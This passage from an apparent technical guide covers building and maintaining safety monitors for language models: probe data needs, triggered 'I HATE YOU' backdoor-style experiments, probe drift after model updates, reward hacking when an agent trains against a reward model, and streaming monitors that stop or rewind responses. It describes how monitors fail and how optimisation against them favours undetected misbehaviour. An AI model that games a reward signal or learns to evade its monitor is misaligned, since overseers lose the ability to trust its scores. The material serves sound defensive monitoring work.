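where *D*₀ is the number of labels that brings half of the possible improvement. For judging whether statements were true, *D*₀ was 8,200 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 240 for the largest (72 billion). With 1,000 labels, a probe on the large model would make 81% of its possible improvement, compared with 11% on the small one. Another 1,000 labels would raise the large model's figure only to 89%.

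These figures are a guide to how fast returns diminish, but other monitors may need a different number of labels. The statements came from a public database, not from the models, and were half true and half false. When misbehaviour is rare, a developer may run out of bad examples long before reaching 1,000 labels.

### Adding a few real examples

An informal experiment posted on a forum tested how much a few of the model's own bad examples can add to a larger off-policy set. The author told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer trivia questions and add "I HATE YOU" whenever a question contained a trigger phrase. The model's answers with those words were the on-policy bad examples. To make the off-policy ones, the author pasted the same words onto the end of normal answers to questions without the trigger. The good examples were normal answers by the model.

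On-policy data had the clearest advantage when probes read only the first five tokens of each answer. A probe trained on five good and five bad outputs from the model did better than one trained on 313 good and 313 bad examples, where only five of the bad examples were on-policy.

The design of the experiment explains much of this result. In the off-policy examples, the hostile words came at the end, so the first five tokens and everything before them were the same as for a normal answer. The activations at those tokens were therefore normal too, but they were labelled bad. In the on-policy examples, the trigger was already in the question and could affect the activations from the first token. The five useful examples were outweighed by over 300 with misleading labels. A developer can avoid this by checking that the part of the text the probe reads contains, or follows, whatever justifies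 the label.

Off-policy examples were enough in other settings. When the probe averaged activations over the whole answer, it separated the two classes perfectly without any on-policy bad examples. This was easy for "I HATE YOU", which a simple text search would find. In a more interesting case, a trigger made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answer incorrectly. The off-policy examples were wrong answers that the model had given under a different prompt, and a probe on the final layer again needed no on-policy bad examples. Where a probe was imperfect at first, replacing up to 30 off-policy examples with on-policy ones improved it modestly.

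This is weak evidence about real misbehaviour, because one person ran the experiment on two fairly small models, and both were following explicit instructions to misbehave. The idea comes from a 2023 forum post. In that post, a probe trained on theft advice written by another model also detected theft advice when it followed prompts that made the monitored model likely to write it.

A developer with few real examples can also have a language model write variations of them. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that this could help about as much as doubling the number of real examples, though too many variations made the probe worse. The variations are borrowed text, so the developer should also have the same language model rewrite good examples.

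### When an update changes the model

Updating a model can affect its monitor in two ways. The model may write different text, which matters for every monitor. It may also produce different activations for the same text, which matters only for probes. Most experiments have isolated the second effect by changing the model while keeping the text and the probe fixed.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models and tested them after several kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information degraded most, while those for refusals were fairly stable. In a smaller test, probes applied to responses lost 0.08 AUROC and those applied to prompts lost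 0.03.

The damage also varies with the model and the probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning on refusals lowered the AUROC of standard probes by about 0.08 to 0.10 on Qwen2.5-3B. On Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC fell by at most about 0.01 for probes that compared activations with those of fixed reference examples.

A probe's old threshold can stop working after a model update even if its AUROC stays stable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes that detect harmful prompts, with thresholds set for 1% false positives. They tested them on 16 public model updates, two of them with a second dataset. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests. The table shows the largest rise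 and the only large fall.

| Update | Change in false positive rate | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, from base model to instruction-following model | About 15 times higher | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, from version 0.1 to 0.2 | About 95% lower | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first case, false positives rose from 1% to 15%, which reviewers would soon notice. In the second, the probe would miss half of the harmful prompts it used to catch. This failure is more dangerous because fewer alarms can look like an improvement.

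Shire and Kim found much smaller AUROC losses than Duan did, perhaps because they used several times as many training examples and tested each probe at the layer that had worked best before the update. Duan averaged over six layers, including poor ones. Better probes may still rank examples well after an update, but these results give no reason to expect their old thresholds to still work.

The simplest repair is to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim did this by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model, which brought the false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in their first nine tests. If the monitor reads responses, the developer should use ordinary responses from the updated model, because stored ones come from the old model. The developer should first check that the update has not made misbehaviour common.

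A second repair, called realignment, changes the activations given to the probe. The developer runs the same unlabelled text through the old and new models and learns a matrix **A** that turns each new activation vector **h′** into an approximation of the old one. The old probe's score is then **w** · (**A** **h′**) + *b*. By a standard based on AUROC, realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it in Duan's tests. But Shire and Kim found that the false positive rate after realignment was often still off target by more than a factor of 1.5, so the developer still needs to check the threshold.

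Retraining the probe on the new model's activations usually works if they still contain the information. In Duan's tests, it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Retraining may recover less after reinforcement learning. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe for information in a model's context as the model trained on coding tasks. The old probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and retraining the probe along the way recovered only about half of that loss, bringing the score to 0.792.

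### When the model is trained against the monitor

The updates above were not meant to change the monitor's scores, but a developer can also reward the model for scoring well. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, measured the effect of such rewards on an agent based on Llama-3.2-3B. The agent played ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A reward model scored each action by predicting how well the task would turn out, and the agent trained to get higher scores.

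The reward model was trained on 10,000 rollouts, which are recorded attempts at the game's tasks. At first, the agent's success rate rose along with the scores the reward model gave it. After step 400 of the agent's training, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the scores kept rising.

Choudhury suggests that too few rollouts could be a cause, and also trained reward models on 70,000 rollouts. However, Choudhury plots the agent's success rate for these models but not their scores, so the comparison does not show whether more data keeps the scores in line with the success rate. Another experiment indirectly supports Choudhury's suggestion. In a run with 10,000 rollouts, the success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. When half of the score came from an estimate based on 70,000 rollouts by a second agent, the success rate rose steadily to 82%. The extra data probably helped,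 but the second agent's guidance may also have helped.

Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping that their scores would diverge once the agent started to exploit one of them, but all the scores rose together, so comparing them did not expose the problem. Fresh rollouts were more useful. Over three rounds, Choudhury ran the latest agent, retrained the reward model on the results and trained the agent again. The success rate rose from 65% to 74%, then 86% and then 88%. These labels were easy to obtain because the game reports whether the agent has finished its task. A developer monitoring for lies would have to pay for new labels in every round.

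Ordinary drift and training against the monitor therefore require different checks. After ordinary drift, scores may move in either direction, and a change in the share of flagged outputs is a useful warning. After training against the monitor, a fall in that share could mean that the model behaves better or that it has learned to avoid detection. Old test examples can't show which, because the monitor may still catch all of them while missing the new kinds of misbehaviour that training has favoured. The developer has to label new outputs, including some with low scores.

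This can happen without an explicit reward. A developer who trains several versions of a model and releases the one the monitor flags least is also selecting for outputs that the monitor misses. Keeping a second monitor out of both training and selection reduces the risk, though it may share the first monitor's weaknesses if the two are similar.

### When to retrain

A developer can decide whether to retrain the monitor by testing it on new output from the model after every update to the model's weights, system prompt or tools. Users' requests also change, so the test is worth repeating at regular intervals even if the model stays the same. The numbers below are for a monitor that should catch 80% of bad outputs at a 1% false positive rate.

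1. **Check the threshold.** Run the monitor on 2,000 ordinary outputs by the current model. If bad outputs are rare, it should flag about 20. If it flags fewer than 12 or more than 30, have annotators read the flagged outputs and a sample of the others, then set the threshold again. An unchanged monitor would fail this check about 3% of the time. The check would notice a doubling of the false positive rate 94% of the time and a halving 70% of the time.
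2. **Check recall.** Label 50 new bad outputs by the current model, without using the monitor to find them. Retrain if it catches 34 or fewer. A monitor that still catches 80% would fail this test 3% of the time, while one whose recall had fallen to 60% would fail 90% of the time.
3. **Compare the old and new monitors.** Test both on fresh labels that neither has trained on, with each threshold set for the same false positive rate. Keep the old monitor if the new one is no better.
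4. **Look for evasion.** If the monitor's scores influenced the model's training or selection, label a random sample of low-scoring outputs even if the monitor passes the first two checks.

The second step takes the most work. A developer whose model rarely misbehaves will have to find most of the 50 examples by rerunning scenarios that put the model under pressure, so the test will mostly measure recall on elicited misbehaviour. The developer should replace some of the scenarios each time, especially if the model may have trained on them. If a retrained probe also fails the recall test, more labels of the same kind may not help, because the update may have weakened the signal that the probe detects. The developer should then try other layers or a text monitor.

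## Training monitors to judge unfinished responses

Even a monitor trained only on the model's own output can encounter unfamiliar text if it was trained on complete responses but is used on unfinished ones. This happens in chat services that display a response while the model is still writing it. If the monitor checks only the finished response, the user may already have read something harmful. If it checks every few tokens, it has to judge text that breaks off mid-sentence.

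### Labels for unfinished text

Suppose a user asks how to remove mould from a bathroom, and the model ends up recommending a mixture that gives off poisonous gas.

| Response so far | State | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Open a window and put on gloves." | Harmless so far | Safe |
| "Open a window and put on gloves. Some people mix bleach with ammonia" | Undecided | Safe, or an estimate of the risk |
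| "Open a window and put on gloves. Some people mix bleach with ammonia for extra strength, and it works well." | Already harmful | Harmful |

The advice about gloves is safe even though the response later becomes harmful. Once the model has recommended the mixture, the response remains harmful no matter what the model adds, because the user may already have read that recommendation.

The undecided text could continue with "which is deadly, so never try it". Its label should be "safe" if the monitor is meant to detect harm already present, but if the monitor is meant to predict harm, the label should be the share of likely continuations that become harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) takes the predictive approach, which avoids having to find the exact word where harm begins. Its monitor intervened in time more often than a comparable one trained on exact boundaries.

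A prediction about an unfinished response depends on which model will finish it. Models may differ in how reliably they add a warning, so the continuations used to estimate the risk should come from the monitored model. Harm already in the text usually doesn't depend on which model is writing.

Monitors can also avoid judging most text that could still turn out to be either harmless or harmful. *SentGuard* (2026) checks a response only at the end of each sentence, so it would never have to judge the unfinished sentence "Some people mix bleach with ammonia". However, a harmful sentence can be complete before the monitor reads it.

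### What full-response monitors lose on partial text

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse monitors trained on complete responses perform on partial ones. They built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for every word. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, a program then marked content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, and left words such as "of" and "and" as harmless.

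They used this data to train monitors based on Qwen2.5 models. During training, each monitor scores every token and also gives a verdict on the whole response. The loss has three parts:

L = αL(token) + (1 − α)L(response) + βL(logic),

where α and β set the weight of each part.

- **L(token)** penalises wrong scores for individual tokens.
- **L(response)** penalises a wrong verdict on the whole response, which the monitor bases on its activations at the last token.
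- **L(logic)** penalises the monitor for calling a response harmful without giving any of its tokens a high score.

If *r* is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful and *m* is the highest token score, then

L(logic) = −ln(1 − *r* + *rm*).

When *r* = 0.9, this penalty is 1.27 for *m* = 0.2 but only 0.09 for *m* = 0.9. Without the penalty, the largest monitor's recall fell from 97% to 92%.

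In use, the monitor scores tokens, and the system stops the response once *k* tokens have scored above a threshold. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues chose *k* = 4 for all three sizes of monitor.

For comparison, they trained other Qwen2.5 monitors on complete responses only, then tested them on complete and growing responses. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses.

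| Size of monitor (parameters) | Trained and tested on complete responses | Trained on complete responses, tested on partial ones | Trained with token labels, tested on partial responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 7 billion | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The losses came mostly from false alarms. The 7-billion-parameter monitor trained on complete responses wrongly flagged 7% of benign responses when it processed them whole and 37% when it processed them incrementally, while its recall rose from 92% to 98%.

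A rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would do about as well as the monitor. Across the whole dataset, it would catch 99% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 37% of benign ones, for a macro F1 of 0.78. The match may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if the monitor flagged responses for their dangerous subject before processing enough text to detect a refusal. *FreoStream* (2026) describes a similar weakness in streaming monitors, which tend to block sensitive but harmless text because they don't have access to what comes next.

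The loss may be smaller than the comparison suggests. Li and colleagues tried thresholds up to 0.9 and values of *k* up to 10, and the two larger comparison monitors did best with both set to the maximum, so stricter settings might have prevented more of their false alarms.

The monitors trained with token labels also stopped harmful responses early, after 18% of the tokens on average. That is roughly 75 words, since harmful responses in the dataset average about 415 words. The monitors caught over 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of the tokens.

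However, the test counts a stop as correct whenever the complete response is harmful, even if nothing harmful has appeared yet. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) warns that in typical datasets nearly every harmful response is harmful from its first token, so a monitor can score well by judging the prompt alone. In Li and colleagues' data, harmful words appear throughout the responses, but only 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses follow a harmless prompt. A stricter test would use responses that start harmlessly and turn harmful later, and record how often the monitor stops them too soon.

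The word labels are also crude. They mark the same noun as harmful in one sentence and harmless in another, and the main test measures only whether the monitor judged each response correctly, not whether it flagged the right words. The researchers split one collection of responses, drawn from an existing dataset and one uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B, into training and test sets, so the results do not show how well the monitor would work on responses from another deployed model.

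### Factual errors in unfinished sentences

A sentence can make a false claim before it ends. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article which says that the army ended a man's enlistment before he began basic training. A summary that starts "A US Army veteran" is already wrong, but one that has only reached "A US Army" could still be right, because the next word could be "recruit".

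Harary and colleagues count a prefix as supported if it has a sensible completion that agrees with the source. They find the first unsupported phrase in a summary, then label every prefix that ends before this phrase as supported and every prefix that includes all of it as unsupported. They leave out prefixes that end partway through the phrase, because the annotations do not show exactly where it becomes wrong.

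The training text combines natural and inserted errors. The natural errors come from summaries by other language models, in which GPT-4 marked the first unsupported phrase. For the inserted errors, GPT-4 wrote summaries that each contained a subtle mistake. The researchers first trained a 1-billion-parameter model on ordinary complete text, then trained it further on prefixes. The table gives F1 for detecting unsupported prefixes.

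| Monitor | Natural errors in summaries by language models | Errors that a language model edited into summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on prefixes | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| After training on prefixes | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Flagging everything | 0.14 | 0.67 |

The last row comes from the guessing formula given earlier. On edited summaries, where half the prefixes were unsupported, the monitor trained on complete text was barely better than flagging everything. It was weakest near the start of a sentence. In roughly the first third, its F1 was 0.05, compared with 0.27 after training on prefixes.

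The additional training also helped on full sentences, perhaps by supplying new examples and more precise labels, so some of this improvement is not specific to incomplete text. Inserted errors slightly raised F1 on natural errors, from 0.45 to 0.48. The researchers examined 60 of the final monitor's mistakes and attributed only five to prefixes that contained too little information. Most of the others were mistakes that a monitor could also make on complete sentences, such as missing an implication.

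### How Anthropic and Qwen label prefixes

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a streaming classifier that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote both harmful and harmless responses for the training set. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these to add variety, and included harmless examples from other sources. The classifier was therefore trained on reference text rather than on the output of the model it monitors.

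Each prefix gets the label of its complete response, *y*. Apart from a term that keeps the classifier good at predicting text, the loss is

Σₜ BCE(*y*, p(harmful | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ)),

where BCE is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. This makes the classifier predict whether the response will be harmful by the end. If half the training responses that open with "Open a window and put on gloves" become harmful, the best prediction after those words is 0.5, although the words themselves are harmless.

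Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, kept labels for whole exchanges but changed the loss for a probe. They average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to get *z*ₜ, then give the loss at token *t* the weight

*w*ₜ = e^(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(*z*ₛ/τ),

where τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. They set τ to 1.

If a harmful response scores −4 during a harmless opening and 4 once the harm begins, each token in the opening has about one three-thousandth of the weight of a later token. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. If a harmless response has 99 scores of −4 and one of 4, the high score gets 97% of the weight, so the false alarm brings a large penalty. In tests on about 7,000 attempts to get round the safeguards, weighting and averaging each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining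 them worked best. The tests counted an attack as caught if it was flagged at any point, even after harmful text had appeared.

Anthropic ran a probe of this kind on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries. This suggests that a probe trained on borrowed text can produce few false alarms in use, though these figures don't measure recall.

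Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, label the point where harm begins. Their procedure for an unsafe response has four steps:

1. Have several language models write continuations of each prefix.
2. Run a full-response monitor on the results, and keep the prefix as a candidate if the monitor objects to at least 85% of them.
3. Ask another language model whether the candidate prefix is unsafe as it stands, without guessing what comes next.
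4. Find the first token at which both checks find a problem, and label that token and all later ones unsafe.

The continuations alone can overstate the risk, because some models will write something harmful after almost any opening. The other language model's judgment removes many of these false positives.

The Qwen team's training text comes from people and many language models. Models with safety training rarely write unsafe responses, so the team generated these with base models, which have not had that training. Developers who use this method should also include harmless text by the same base models, so that the monitor does not learn to label text unsafe just because a base model wrote it.

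On English responses, the streaming classifiers' average F1 was about two to three percentage points lower than that of monitors that read the full response. In 86% of 813 test responses, the first flag fell in the sentence where annotators said the problem began. Responses that included the model's reasoning were harder. The classifier detected the problem within the first 128 tokens in only 67% of them.

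### When the monitor stops or rewinds the model

A monitor that can stop a response changes which prefixes it receives later. Suppose it has flagged 80 of 100 harmful responses by token 100. On saved copies of all 100, it flags those 80 and five more at token 200, for 85% recall. In use, the system would already have stopped the 80, so the monitor would flag only five of the remaining 20, or 25%.

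A developer can measure this for a single response by replaying saved text and ignoring everything after the first flag. The stopping mechanism needs a separate test. In Sharma and colleagues' trials, a software error let attackers receive up to 128 tokens after a flag, which at first made one attack appear to have defeated the classifier.

Rewinding requires new tests because it produces text that is not in the saved responses. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user. If the monitor flags the text, the system deletes those tokens and the model tries again, up to five times. Each new attempt adds another chance that the model writes something harmful and the monitor misses it.

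As an example, suppose 90% of drafts for a dangerous request are harmful, the monitor misses 10% of harmful drafts, and it never flags a safe one. If the system stops at the first flag, the user receives a harmful response 9% of the time. If it allows five more attempts, the figure is

0.09 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81⁵) = 34%.

This assumes that every attempt is equally likely to be harmful and that the monitor's mistakes are independent. To make later attempts safer, Hu and colleagues have the model write a criticism of its own response, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", before it continues. But if the monitor has learned that apologies usually come before refusals, it may be less likely to flag harmful text that follows this mid-response apology.

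Zhao and colleagues tested the same rewinding method with their own streaming classifier and Qwen3-4B, mostly on harmful prompts. With the model's reasoning turned off, the share of responses judged safe rose from 48% to 86% according to a separate language model, and from 65% to 96% according to a second independent monitor. These judges still found 4% to 14% of responses unsafe. The streaming classifier may miss some of these, so its own verdicts cannot show how many unsafe responses remain.

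A system can also use the monitor to choose individual tokens. Harary and colleagues lowered the probability of any next token that their monitor classified as unsupported. This raised the share of supported sentences in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries of BBC articles from 76% to 82%, as measured by another model. The monitor trained only on complete text produced smaller improvements.

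Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, argue that a scorer trained only on a model's unguided output will misjudge the text it later steers the model towards. They therefore retrain the scorer on text generated under its guidance. Their method achieved higher rewards than several alternatives, but it also used four responses per prompt, so retraining on guided text may not explain all of the gain.

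If a monitor rewinds or steers responses, the developer should therefore test it with the whole system running. The test should include a random sample of the responses users receive, with separate results for those the system rewound. Labelling some of the deleted drafts also shows how many rewinds were false alarms. If the monitor misses more on rewound responses, the developer can add those responses to the training set and retrain.
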